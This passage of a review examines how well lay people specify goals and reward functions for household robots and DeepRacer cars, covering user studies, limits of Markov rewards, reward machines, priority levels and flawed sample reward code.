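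### Facts that were true only for a while

Most of the wrong goals in the main study included an extra fact. People watched the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down, and then listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the facts the robot had to achieve. The robot cannot still be holding the suitcase after putting it down, so no plan satisfies the whole list. Rani and colleagues say these goals read more like a description of the procedure than of the final state.

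About 75% of the wrong goals contained incorrect facts, and apparently just one of the 37 only left something out. (The paper gives that share as 0.027%, evidently a slip for 0.027, or one in 37. Its results table also describes all the wrong answers as subsets of the right one, which contradicts the text.)

Including intermediate steps does less harm in a score table than in a goal, because the facts in a goal must all be true at the same moment, while scores add up over the whole run. For example, a user can give the robot 5 points for picking up the suitcase and 50 for ending the task with the suitcase on the floor, and the robot can earn both.

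Points for intermediate steps also kept the coffee robot hovering and the virtual dogs on the garden path. But Rani and colleagues note that agents in their domains cannot get stuck in loops, so their study left out the kind of failure that caused the most trouble in the earlier experiments. Writing a working reward function is therefore much easier for its tasks than it would be for a real kitchen. The 47% here and the experts' identical success rate in the hardest layout of Hungry Thirsty aren't comparable, because the tasks are too different.

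With the clearer videos, the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%. Five people is a small sample, but a jump that large suggests that many participants in the main study understood goals well enough but failed to notice when a fact stopped being true. If so, 18% probably understates how well people would do at home, because a person who wants a suitcase by the door already knows how things should end up and doesn't have to work it out from a video.

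### More work, and less confidence

Score tables took people more effort than goals. In a small pilot, one person said of the score table, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this." In the main study, score tables took 149 seconds on average and goals took 82. On the NASA-TLX scale for mental demand, score tables averaged 12.7 out of 20 and goals 9.4. Ratings for effort, frustration and time pressure were also higher for score tables, and only physical demand showed no clear difference. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify, and 11 found them more intuitive.

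The tests behind these comparisons overstate the statistical significance because they count 45 answers from 15 people as if they came from 45 people. The difference is probably real, though, because rewards also took longer and scored higher on mental demand in the variant without actions, where each person gave only one answer per method.

Some of the extra work may come from the size of the table, since filling in about 30 cells takes longer than choosing from a list of six or seven facts. When people scored only the facts, rewards took 42% longer than goals, compared with 81% longer in the main study. The comparison is loose because that variant used only one domain, but the result fits Rani and colleagues' suggestion that a better interface might narrow the gap.

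People also misjudged their own work. In the main study, they rated their performance higher for goals (14.2) than for rewards (10.2), even though they got more than twice as many rewards right as goals. (A high score on the standard NASA-TLX performance scale means poor performance, but ratings here were highest on the easy prediction task, so a high rating almost certainly meant "I did well".) Choosing between the two interfaces based on users' self-ratings would therefore have favored the one with more errors.

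### Are people equally good at both?

The claim that goals and rewards worked equally well rests on small numbers. Rewards did much better in the main study, so the support comes from the two variants and the prediction task. With the clearer videos, goals and rewards differed by one answer out of 15, and those 15 answers came from five people. In the variant without actions, both methods got 10 out of 15.

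For a result of 10 out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 38% to 88%. The two methods could differ by 20 or 30 percentage points and still fairly easily produce this tie, so the tie does not show that they work equally well. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then test enough people to rule out a gap that large.

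Rani and colleagues also graded the two methods differently. They compared each goal with a list of the correct facts, allowing extra facts if they were true in the final state. For each score table, they ran value iteration and checked whether the resulting trajectory was similar to the one in the video. Many different tables can produce the same trajectory, so there were more ways to get a score table right than a goal.

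A reward function could count as correct even if it also allowed other behaviour, and four of the 21 correct ones in the main study were underspecified in this way. A goal with a missing fact, however, counted as wrong. This difference in grading doesn't explain the whole gap, because without those four, 17 of 45 reward functions (38%) would still be correct, about twice the rate for goals. Goals with contradictory facts would also have failed in simulation, because no robot could have carried them out.

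Participants overspecified more often than they underspecified, contrary to what Rani and colleagues had expected. Sixteen of the 45 reward functions in the main study were correct but included more scores than necessary, as did every correct answer in both variants. The extra scores did no harm in the trajectory participants had watched, but the study did not test the same table with the furniture moved or from a different starting point, where an extra score might well change the robot's behaviour.

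Even if lay people are equally good at specifying reward functions and goals, they are not especially good at either. In the two variants, about a third of the reward functions were wrong, although the tasks had no randomness, no loops and only a handful of facts. The study does undermine the assumption that lay people find goals easy to specify but cannot write reward functions. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

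There seems to have been no replication by late 2026. Shi and Knox propose a reward design procedure for non-experts and cite the earlier research on experts' mistakes, but they report no user study of their own. Instead of choosing weights, people would compare made-up trajectories, such as a faster trip with a bumpier ride and a slower, smoother one. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. No one has yet tested whether lay people could answer such questions consistently, or get through the earlier step of deciding what to measure.

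### Did the actions help?

Rewards beat goals in the main study, where people scored combinations of facts and actions, but the two methods tied in the variant without actions. Rani and colleagues infer that actions had helped people think through the task step by step, and that it is harder to write rewards for states alone.

The share of correct rewards rose from 47% to 67% when the actions were removed. Rewards lost their lead because the share of correct goals rose even more, from 18% to 67%. If anything, the raw numbers suggest that the simpler table was easier.

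These results don't show whether leaving actions out of the table helps. The variant used different participants and only the suitcase task, which may have been the easiest of the three. Rani and colleagues also fixed the state in which the task ended, so participants did not have to score the exit action. A proper test would give two groups the same task and videos, but include actions in only one group's table. The answer would be useful to interface designers because leaving out the actions cuts the number of cells from about 30 to six or seven.

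### Choosing the right video

The prediction scores of 91% and 93% are hard to compare with the much lower scores for writing. Participants made their predictions by choosing from three videos, so guessing would have produced 33%. They only had to recognize which video fitted best, and could eliminate the others. Someone who has written a faulty reward function has no such list and must imagine what the robot might do, including things no one would think to put in a video.

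People do far worse when they have to check whether an objective rules out every bad outcome. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with a set of rules for the blue team, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer "yes", "no, because some permitted plans lose", or "no, because no plan can obey the rules".

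On average, participants got 45% right, when guessing would give about 33%. They were good at recognizing valid rules, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were thus often missing underspecification, the flaw that worries Rani and colleagues most. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Participants in general were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

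Logical formulas are harder to read than a table of points, so the 45% and the 91% don't measure the same skill. Still, Siu and colleagues asked a question closer to the one a robot's owner needs to answer. A person who picks the intended behaviour out of three videos understands the table, but may not notice what else it permits.

### What goals and rewards can express

The two methods also differ in which tasks they can express. Rani and colleagues prove two propositions about this difference for domains without randomness.

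Any possible trajectory that never visits the same state twice is optimal under some reward function, even if no goal makes it optimal (Proposition 1). For example, a reward function can make a robot take the suitcase on a detour around the table before going to the door, but no goal can, because there is always a shorter way to reach the same final state.

The proof then uses a reward function that is zero everywhere to make the detour optimal. Every behaviour earns a return of 0, so every behaviour is optimal, including the detour. This is valid under the definition, but it means that a user who handed in a blank table would have successfully specified every trajectory. The robot would have no reason to prefer the detour to standing still or damaging the suitcase.

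A reward of +1 for each intended action and −1 for any other would produce the intended behavior, as long as the reward can depend on the whole state. The score table in the study adds a separate score for each fact, so it cannot, for instance, make a robot beep when exactly one of two doors is open and stay silent otherwise.

Proposition 2 turns a goal into a reward function. Every fact in the goal gets the same positive score for the exit action, and all other cells are zero. Rani and colleagues explain that the agent earns a reward only by exiting after it has satisfied the goal, and that discounting encourages it to do so quickly. If this worked, a user could write a goal and the software would fill in the numbers.

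It works for a goal with one fact. With more than one, the formula as written also rewards a partly finished job, since each fact earns its own score. Suppose the goal has two facts worth 10 each. A robot that has achieved one can exit immediately for 10, or take k more steps to achieve the other and exit for 20γᵏ. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, finishing is worth 10.3 if it takes 13 more steps but only 9.8 if it takes 14, so the robot quits. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would quit if the rest of the job took 69 steps or more. The proposition therefore holds only if the discount factor is close enough to 1 for the length of the task, or if the robot receives the reward only when every fact is true.

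Reward functions have limits of their own. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether a task is described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. A household version would be a robot that serves two guests in turn. One should get tea and the other coffee, and it doesn't matter who gets which. The state tells the robot which guest is in front of it, but not what it served before. Write T₁ and C₁ for what tea and coffee for the first guest add to the return, and T₂ and C₂ for the second guest:

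| First guest | Second guest | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | coffee | yes | T₁ + C₂ |
| coffee | tea | yes | C₁ + T₂ |
| tea | tea | no | T₁ + T₂ |
| coffee | coffee | no | C₁ + C₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to T₁ + T₂ + C₁ + C₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. A lay user could easily want this ranking and spend hours adjusting the four scores without achieving it.

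The remedy is to include what the robot served last in the state, so that a reward for serving a different drink the second time works. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that Abel and colleagues resolved a counterexample in a later paper by constructing a richer state like this. Another of their examples matters less in practice, because it requires ranking one policy above another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies behave identically, so a user would have no reason to prefer either.

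Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on tasks defined by random sets of acceptable policies, in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A user who moves house might therefore need a new reward function, even though what they want hasn't changed.

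*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) continues this work with conditions for tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should be careful about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

This means that a good interface has to handle memory somehow, because ordinary instructions often contain words like "then", "again" and "the other one". None of this explains the errors in Rani and colleagues' study, where every task had a correct reward function.

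### Reward machines

Rani and colleagues suggest *reward machines* as a promising way to help people write rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward machine as a small set of stages with rules for moving between them. Events such as picking up coffee move the machine to a new stage, and the reward depends on both the stage and the event. The agent takes the current stage into account when it chooses an action, which gives it the memory that the tea-and-coffee robot lacked.

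Their running example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | robot gets coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Any Markov reward can be written as a reward machine with a single stage, and machines with more stages can express sequences, loops and conditions. Reward machines cannot count without limit, so they cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the robot has visited a room.

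Reward machines may suit the way the participants thought, because they can represent the stages of a job. Participants who wrote "the robot is holding the suitcase" into their goals were describing one such stage. But the user or someone else still has to choose the events and the reward values, and the robot has to be able to detect each event.

Software can now do much of the writing. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a language model write reward machines from plain English instructions. In 114 of 120 attempts, the result was equivalent to a machine written by experts. The instructions were short and precise, though, such as to open both a drawer and a window, or to visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one. In one simulated task, a robot using an expert's reward machine had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded 97% of the time with perfect event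 detection, but 53% when an AI model detected the events from images.

Parac and Ardon did not test their system with lay users, and Rani and colleagues left the comparison with reward machines to future work. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew and Wang (2025) propose that people without technical training specify the most important parts of the Markov decision process and let the robot work out how to satisfy them.

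## Programming a household robot with goals and priority levels

Ayalew and Wang tested their proposal on 409 people, whereas Rani and colleagues tested theirs on 15 at a time. Each person programmed a simulated household robot with one of four interfaces. Two were conventional and two used reinforcement learning, and none required people to enter a number. In the simplest interface, people only described what should be true at the end, and the software generated the reward function. About 60% of those programs worked, compared with 72% of programs written as ordinary step-by-step instructions.

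### Four ways to move a toy

The robot works in a house with a kitchen, a bedroom, a playroom and a porch. Users program it by dragging blocks together on a screen, much as children do in the programming language Scratch. In one task, the robot has to bring a toy to the playroom from a room that changes with every run. Each interface allows a solution along these lines:

| Interface | A program that moves the toy |
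|---|---|
| Step sequence | Go to the kitchen. If a toy is in the room, pick it up. Do the same in the bedroom and on the porch. Go to the playroom. Put down the item. |
| If-then rules | If the program started, go to the kitchen. If I arrived at the kitchen and a toy is in the room, pick up the toy. If I arrived at the kitchen and no toy is in the room, go to the bedroom. (Similar rules cover the bedroom and the porch.) If I picked up an item, go to the playroom. If I arrived at the playroom, put down the item. |
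| Full MDP | *Goal:* I am in the playroom and a toy is in the room. *Actions:* go to each of the four rooms, pick up the toy, put down the toy. *States:* Which room am I in? Are my hands empty? Is a toy in the room? |
| Goals only | *Goal:* I am in the playroom and a toy is in the room. |

The robot carries out a step sequence from top to bottom, and the user can add loops and conditions. If-then rules have no order; each takes effect whenever its event happens, as in popular services for controlling smart-home devices.

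In the full MDP interface, the user lists the components of the MDP, including the states and actions, and the software works out what the robot should do. The list has to be complete, because the robot cannot use an action or respond to a state that the user left out. The goals-only interface includes every state and action automatically.

In both interfaces, the software assigns a reward to every state that satisfies a goal and then computes a policy. Ayalew and Wang timed this on an ordinary laptop using value iteration, which Booth and colleagues also used to test their experts' rewards. The median time for a goals-only program was about 0.05 seconds, so the robot could respond to a new goal almost at once.

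### From reward values to priority levels

Some of the same researchers had earlier planned to let users set reward values themselves. *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*, a short design sketch by Zhao, Littman and colleagues, describes a tool in which the user picks outcomes from a menu and assigns a value to each. The examples involve social situations, such as a shop robot that might earn rewards for satisfied customers and would also have to cope with people who block its way or kick it.

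In the sketch, a user who found states and actions confusing could write an if-then rule instead, such as "if a person starts hitting the robot, then the robot should run away". The software would infer that hitting is a relevant state and running away a relevant action. It would also recommend states and actions to add or remove. For the shop robot, it might suggest adding the customer's age, since children may be more unruly. The user would then watch the policy develop during training and could change the policy or the definition of the task.

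By 2025, most of the earlier design was gone. If-then rules had become a competing interface instead of a way to specify the MDP, the recommendations had been dropped, and the robot moved toys and coffee instead of calming customers. Instead of setting reward values themselves, users put each goal in a slot for high, medium or low priority, and the software turned these levels into rewards of 5, 3 and 1.

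Ayalew and Wang made this change because even experts struggle to choose rewards, and they worried that numbers would overwhelm everyone else. They also argue that three levels are enough at home, where people usually have a few main goals and perhaps some secondary ones. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, since no group in their study used numbers. Rani and colleagues' participants did about as well with scores as with goals.

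### Fewer blocks, more wrong programs

Ayalew and Wang recruited people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to an interface. About a third had taken a course or tutorial in programming, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Participants read a lesson, took a quiz, built practice programs and then worked on three of ten household tasks. The session took 70 minutes on average, and participants received $12.

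If a task had random elements, the researchers counted a program as correct only if it succeeded in all five runs from different starting conditions.

| | Step sequence | If-then rules | Full MDP | Goals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 72% | 68% | 51% | 60% |
| SUS score | 67.9 | 68.9 | 54.5 | 61.6 |
| Blocks per program | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per program | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
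| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.31 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

People using the full MDP interface wrote significantly fewer correct programs than people using any other interface. Goals-only users did not differ significantly from people who wrote if-then rules, but they did significantly worse than people who wrote step sequences (p = 0.010, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred). After adjustment for the task and for people's age, gender and programming experience, the odds of a correct program were about twice as high with step sequences as with goals only. In their abstract, Ayalew and Wang call the goals-only results similar to those of both conventional interfaces, which is fair only for if-then rules.

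All of these percentages may be somewhat too high because Ayalew and Wang excluded 53 people who had submitted empty programs. They do not report how many of them had used each interface. If more people gave up on one interface than on the others, excluding them raised its score the most.

Goals-only programs were less than half as long as step sequences but took people about as much time to write, presumably because they spent the time working out what to write. Ayalew and Wang expect short programs to be an advantage as people gain practice, but this can't be tested in a single session.

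*Item Benchmarks for the System Usability Scale* (Lewis and Sauro, 2018) gives a curve for grading usability scores, based on 241 industrial studies and surveys. On this curve, both conventional interfaces get a C, the average grade, and both reinforcement-learning interfaces get a D. Ayalew and Wang describe the goals-only interface's score of 61.6 as high, but it falls between the 15th and 34th percentiles. They correctly report that it did not differ significantly from the conventional interfaces' scores. It also did not differ significantly from the full MDP's 54.5.

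Users' confidence was a poor predictor of whether their programs were correct. Goals-only users rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, although two in five of their programs were wrong.

### Tasks where goals held up better

Writing a goal should be most useful when the user would otherwise have to plan for many cases. When the toy's room is unknown, for example, a step sequence or a set of rules has to deal with each room, while the goal stays the same.

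On eight of the ten tasks, goals-only users did not do significantly worse than either conventional group. The exceptions were moving three pieces of mail off the porch and taking either coffee or mail to the kitchen, depending on which was there. Only about 31 people per interface attempted each task, so the statistical tests could detect only large differences.

To find out what makes a task suitable for goals, Ayalew and Wang compared pairs of tasks that differed in one feature. They concluded that goals-only users coped relatively well when the starting situation or the destination was uncertain, and when there were many possibilities to check. But the task without the feature was the coffee-or-mail task in two of these three comparisons and the mail-on-the-porch task in the third. Goals-only users had done badly on both, so they would have seemed to cope relatively well with almost any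 other task.

It is plausible that goals sometimes beat a conventional interface, but the study's only evidence for this comes from the toy task, and it is weak. Ayalew and Wang report that goals-only users did significantly better on that task than people who wrote if-then rules. They also say in their discussion that goals beat step sequences on such tasks, but their tests do not show this. The study's *Supplementary Material* lists no significant difference on the toy task. The paper also gives the same test statistic, 7.44, for goals beating rules on the toy task and for rules beating goals on the coffee-or-mail task, so one of the two may be a copying error.

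### What people got wrong

The researchers sorted the mistakes in the wrong programs by type. The percentages below are out of the people who submitted at least one wrong program with a given interface, and one person could make several types of mistake.

| Mistake | Full MDP | Goals only |
|---|---|---|
| Left out necessary states or actions | 49% | – |
| Overlooked a situation | 25% | 46% |
| Wrote the steps as goals | 38% | 34% |
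| Gave no clear order of priority | 23% | 30% |
| Wrote a goal that conflicts with what the robot senses | 23% | 20% |
| Misused "and" | 8% | 12% |

(The figures are probably approximate. The percentages for all four interfaces imply 170 people with wrong programs, but the supplement gives a total of 147.)

Omitted states and actions were the biggest problem with the full MDP interface. If a user forgets to include "go to the porch", the robot can never fetch a toy from there, even if the goal is perfect. Zhao and colleagues had planned automatic recommendations to address this problem, so the 51% reflects how people did without that help. The goals-only interface prevents the mistake by including all states and actions, but it requires more computation.

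When people programmed with goals only, their most common mistake was overlooking a situation. In one task, for example, the robot had to take mail to the kitchen or coffee to the bedroom, and several people programmed it to move only one of them. Ayalew and Wang leave this mistake out of their main discussion of errors, but it matters because it was about as common with step sequences (48%) and if-then rules (45%). Zhao and colleagues say one attraction of reinforcement learning is that the user doesn't have to spell out every scenario. The software finds the route in each scenario, but the user still has to think of everything they want done.

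#### Steps in place of goals

About a third of the goals-only users who made mistakes listed every stage of the job as a goal, much like Rani and colleagues' participants, who listed "the robot is holding the suitcase". Suppose a user gives high priority to both "I am holding a toy" and "I am in the playroom and a toy is in the room". If the robot earns the reward for every step it spends in a goal state, it can pick up the toy and collect 5 points per step by holding it. Leaving the toy in the playroom also earns 5 points per step, so the robot gains nothing by putting it down.

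Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, accept that people think in steps and use software to convert the steps into goals. The user lists the steps for a hospital robot, and the software removes any that later steps imply. For example, delivering ibuprofen to the doctor implies picking it up first. For each remaining step, the user chooses whether the action itself matters or only its result.

Li and Porfirio tested this online with 61 people. About half had a fixed task: the patient must have ibuprofen and the doctor must have an X-ray file. Among those whose instructions achieved both outcomes, the average list shrank from 9.5 steps to 3.9. When the researchers moved objects around the hospital, the robot needed 25.1 steps on average to follow the original lists and 17.8 after the full conversion. But the tool cannot supply something the user forgot. Seven of the 28 people with usable answers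 missed at least one of the two outcomes, and reviewing the shortened list did not change that.

#### What the robot can sense

The simulated robot perceives only the room it is in and remembers nothing about the others, so the goal for the toy task includes "I am in the playroom". The robot can recognize success only when it is in that room and sees the toy.

Clearing all the toys out of the kitchen is harder to express. The goal has to be "I am in the kitchen and no toy is in the room", which makes the robot return to the kitchen to check that no toys are left. If the goal were only "No toy is in the room", the robot could satisfy it by walking into any room without toys. Ayalew and Wang suggest giving the robot a memory and knowledge of the whole house, so that people can write such goals in the way that comes naturally.

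#### "And" and the order of priority

In ordinary English, "take care of the coffee and the mail" means doing whatever each one requires, but "and" in the interface creates a single goal that is met only when both parts are true at once. In the coffee-or-mail task, joining "coffee is in the kitchen" and "mail is in the kitchen" creates an impossible goal, because only one of them is ever in the house.

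People also confused "and" with priority. In one task, the robot has to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person comes in. One solution is to give "no person is in the room" high priority and "I am in the kitchen" medium priority. When someone enters, the robot then earns 5 points per step if it leaves and 3 if it stays. If both goals have high priority, it gains nothing by leaving.

Joining the two conditions with "and" also fails. Once the person is in the kitchen, the robot earns no reward anywhere, and the quickest way to earn it again is to wait in the kitchen until the person leaves.

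This was the only one of the ten tasks that required priority levels. About 31 goals-only users would have attempted it, and 15 of them, roughly half, failed to set a clear order.

### The arithmetic behind the priority levels

The lesson told users that if the robot could not satisfy two goals at once, it would choose the one with higher priority. The software does not guarantee this. It treats 5, 3 and 1 as ordinary rewards, so distant ones count for less. Ayalew and Wang's benchmark used a discount factor of 0.92, which gives these values for a reward that the robot collects once:

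| Steps away | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2.79 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| 14 | 1.56 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

If the robot can reach only one of two goals, it will choose a low-priority goal that is available now (1.00) over a high-priority goal 20 steps away (0.94). It will also choose an immediate medium-priority goal over a high-priority goal only seven steps away. The same thresholds apply if the robot earns the reward on every step after it reaches the goal, because that multiplies both goals' values by the same amount.

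Priorities also do not guarantee the order of two jobs, even when the robot has time for both. In a practice task, users learned to make the robot bring the coffee before the mail by giving the coffee high priority and the mail medium priority. Suppose each delivery takes four steps and earns its reward once. Bringing the coffee first is then worth 5 × 0.92⁴ + 3 × 0.92⁸ ≈ 5.12, and bringing the mail first is worth about 4.72, so the robot starts with the coffee. But if the coffee takes seven steps because it is further away, coffee first is worth about 3.99 and mail first about 4.15, so with the same priorities the robot brings the mail first.

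This probably had little effect on the study's results, since the tasks were short and only one needed priorities. It would matter more in a real house, where a robot may take hundreds of small steps to cross a room. The user is also less likely to spot the problem than someone who typed in the numbers, because the interface shows neither the rewards nor the discount factor.

Spreading the rewards further apart would help, but with a discount factor of 0.92, a high reward 50 steps away has to be about 65 times a low one to outweigh it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a cleaner solution with algorithms that keep the goals separate. They maximize the return for the most important goal and use the next goal only to choose among the policies that do equally well on the first. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters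 only if the first letters are the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single-number reward can represent such strict preferences.

A household user may not want strict priority, though. Someone who ranks coffee above mail would probably not want the robot to ignore the mail all morning so that the coffee arrives one second sooner.

Part of the problem is that "high priority" has several everyday meanings. In Li and Porfirio's tool, priority means order in time, so the robot finishes everything in the first group before it starts the next. Ayalew and Wang's lesson used the word both for which goal comes first and for which goal wins in a conflict, while their software treated it as how much each goal is worth. A good interface would let users choose which meaning they intend.

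### Finding out why the robot stands still

Users of all four interfaces could run a program and watch the simulated robot. Watching helps more when the program is a sequence of steps, because the robot stops or goes wrong at a particular instruction. A goals-only program may be a single line, and the robot's actions come from a calculation the user never sees. Ayalew and Wang report that mistakes often left the robot motionless or behaving oddly, and that people had no tool for finding the cause. They suggest letting users add rewards and penalties on the spot and watch the robot's plan change.

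*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes an earlier system and gives some idea of how much it helps users to see the plan. In the study, 32 people at the US Naval Research Laboratory programmed a robot to help clear up after dinner. They drew a chain of checkpoints, each with facts that should be true at that point, and a planner filled in the actions. About half of them could also open a viewer that showed the planned actions on a map.

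Only 14 of the 32 participants produced a correct or nearly correct plan. In interviews, some said goals were hard to reason about and that thinking in actions came more naturally. People with the viewer made plans that left significantly less work for a human. They also gave the system a higher SUS score (67.4 compared with 59.0), but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

The viewer helped only the people who used it to check their work or fix errors. Eight of the 17 people who had it did this, and their plans could achieve an average of 3.6 of the task's four objectives. Four ignored it and averaged 0.75. Two relied on it heavily but could not fix the problems they saw, and they averaged 0.5. Porfirio and colleagues also found that people more familiar with robots made better plans, so the successful users may have done well partly because of experience. The researchers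 recommend showing feedback automatically after each change instead of waiting for the user to open the viewer.

*SHRIMP* (2026) found that an interactive view of a robot's plan made users feel more in control and made the robot's behaviour more transparent to them. However, users who feel in control may still write incorrect programs, as the confident goals-only users showed.

### A small house with reliable skills

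The simulated robot could already navigate and pick things up, and the researchers chose tasks with clear results. They judged programs by where the objects, the robot and the person ended up, so a program could pass even if the robot behaved in ways its owner would dislike, such as carrying hot coffee past a toddler. Real users would also have to decide what they wanted, while participants in the study read it in the instructions.

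Ayalew and Wang expect their findings to apply outside the home, because most robot jobs involve moving around and handling objects. Some of the errors probably would carry over, since Rani and colleagues' participants also wrote steps as goals in a different set of tasks. The goals-only interface's main convenience, automatically including every state and action, is less likely to carry over. With four rooms and a robot that can hold one item, there are only 20 possible arrangements of the robot and one toy, but about 15 million with ten objects. Ayalew and Wang acknowledge that adding skills requires a lot of computation, and they suggest neural networks and other faster methods for larger environments.

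More interfaces have also become available since the study. In *SkillComposer* (2026), people with little or no experience of robotics or programming used plain language to make a robot rearrange a table, prepare a meal and feed someone. A lay user who can type a request may see little reason to drag goal blocks, unless the blocks make the robot's behaviour easier to predict.

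## Reward functions in products for people outside reinforcement learning

Ayalew and Wang kept numbers away from their users, whereas Amazon has learners write a numeric reward function in Python to train DeepRacer, a model racing car. OpenAI and Amazon have since asked software developers for something similar, a *grader* that scores a language model's answers during training. Microsoft's Project Bonsai let engineers state goals instead of writing a reward function. Many people have used these products, but there is very little evidence about how well they wrote their rewards.

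### A racing car and 23 inputs

*DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes a car one-eighteenth the size of a real one that sold for $400. It learns in a simulator and can then drive on a real track. At low speed, less than five minutes of training was enough. The researchers, who all worked for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, tested the car's driving but not whether learners could write good rewards.

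A learner picks a track, a learning algorithm and the speeds and steering angles the car may use, then writes the reward function. AWS's *Create a model* lists 23 inputs that the function receives at each step:

| Subject | Examples of inputs |
|---|---|
| Position | coordinates, distance from the centre line, whether all wheels are on the track |
| Motion | speed, steering angle, direction |
| Lap | percentage completed, steps taken |
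| Track | length, width, points along the centre line |
| Obstacles | location, speed, whether the car has hit one |

This saves the learner much of the work of finding something to measure. The car does not receive these measurements. With the standard camera, it drives using only a small black-and-white image, and it no longer uses the reward function after training.

### Why a reward for speed favours a slow car

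One of AWS's samples shows how to use the speed input. In a shortened form, it is:

```python
def reward_function(params):
    if not params["all_wheels_on_track"]:
        return 0.001
    if params["speed"] < 1.0:
        return 0.5
    return 1.0
```

The comments in the original describe the last line as a high reward for staying on the track and going fast. But a run ends when the car finishes a lap, so a faster car has fewer steps in which to collect rewards. Suppose a lap is 20 metres long and the car takes 15 steps per second, the rate at which its camera sends pictures. The table uses two of the discount factors that AWS recommends:

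| Speed | Steps per lap | Reward per step | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 150 | 1.0 | 78 | 139 |
| 1 m/s | 300 | 1.0 | 95 | 259 |
| 0.5 m/s | 600 | 0.5 | 50 | 226 |

The car earns the most reward at 1 metre per second, the slowest speed that counts as fast. It has the same incentive to go slowly as the coffee robot.

AWS tells learners to adjust the threshold to suit their car, so a learner might raise it to 2 metres per second. This halves the return at 1 metre per second, to 48 with a discount factor of 0.99 or 130 with 0.999. The fastest car now earns the highest return with a discount factor of 0.99, but with 0.999 the slowest car does, at 226 compared with 139 for the fastest. The current instructions list the discount factor among the settings for only one of the two available algorithms, so some learners may never see the setting that determines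 which car earns more.

Another sample is meant to give a bonus for finishing in fewer than 300 steps. According to AWS's list of input parameters, it gives 1 point per step, plus 10 points at every hundredth step if the car is ahead of schedule. Without discounting, a car that finishes in 150 steps earns 160 points, while one that finishes in 299, just ahead of schedule, earns 319.

These samples are meant to demonstrate the inputs rather than to win races. Still, both give more reward for a slower lap, although a short training run may not find the slow strategy. AWS wrote them for people who are learning to design rewards.

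An older tutorial has plainer mistakes. Its code gives 10 points when the car's progress equals 1, apparently meaning the finish line, but progress runs from 0 to 100. The code also sets no reward for most of the lap. AWS warns that even the intended version would let the car wander and drive backwards, and suggests rewarding progress along the way instead.

The software helps with some faults more than others. A "Validate" button checks the code, but the speed reward is valid Python, so it passes. During training, a graph shows the reward and how much of the track the car completes. AWS says training has probably worked if the car keeps completing the track and the reward levels off, but a slow car can meet both conditions. The learner would see the problem in the evaluation, which measures lap times.

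AWS says in its training guide that it is hard to cover all the important behaviours at once, and recommends starting with a simple reward and adding to it. Learners can copy a trained model and continue from there instead of starting again after each change. This is the same trial-and-error method that nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study used.

### What is known about DeepRacer's learners

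Balaji and colleagues report that by 2019 thousands of users had designed their own reward functions and driven a car on a real track. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *The end of an era* (2025) reports that the racing league AWS ran for six years attracted more than 560,000 people from over 150 countries. The product was popular, but these figures don't show how many participants wrote a reward function that did what they meant, or wrote one at all, since the software came with samples they could use unchanged.

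In *Racing to build your AI skills*, Bromall, Mancini and colleagues (2024) surveyed information systems students who entered a DeepRacer competition at a university in Pennsylvania. The students had a two-hour workshop, about six weeks to train their cars, and weekly sessions with a mentor. Of the 43 who signed up, 32 finished.

Students rated their confidence that they could write and implement a model using reinforcement learning at 3.35 out of 5 beforehand and 3.91 afterwards. The difference is weak evidence because the averages mostly compare different people. Only 24 people completed the first survey, 11 completed the second, and nine completed both. Those who dropped out had started with significantly more confidence than those who finished. Bromall and colleagues did not analyse mistakes in the students' reward functions.

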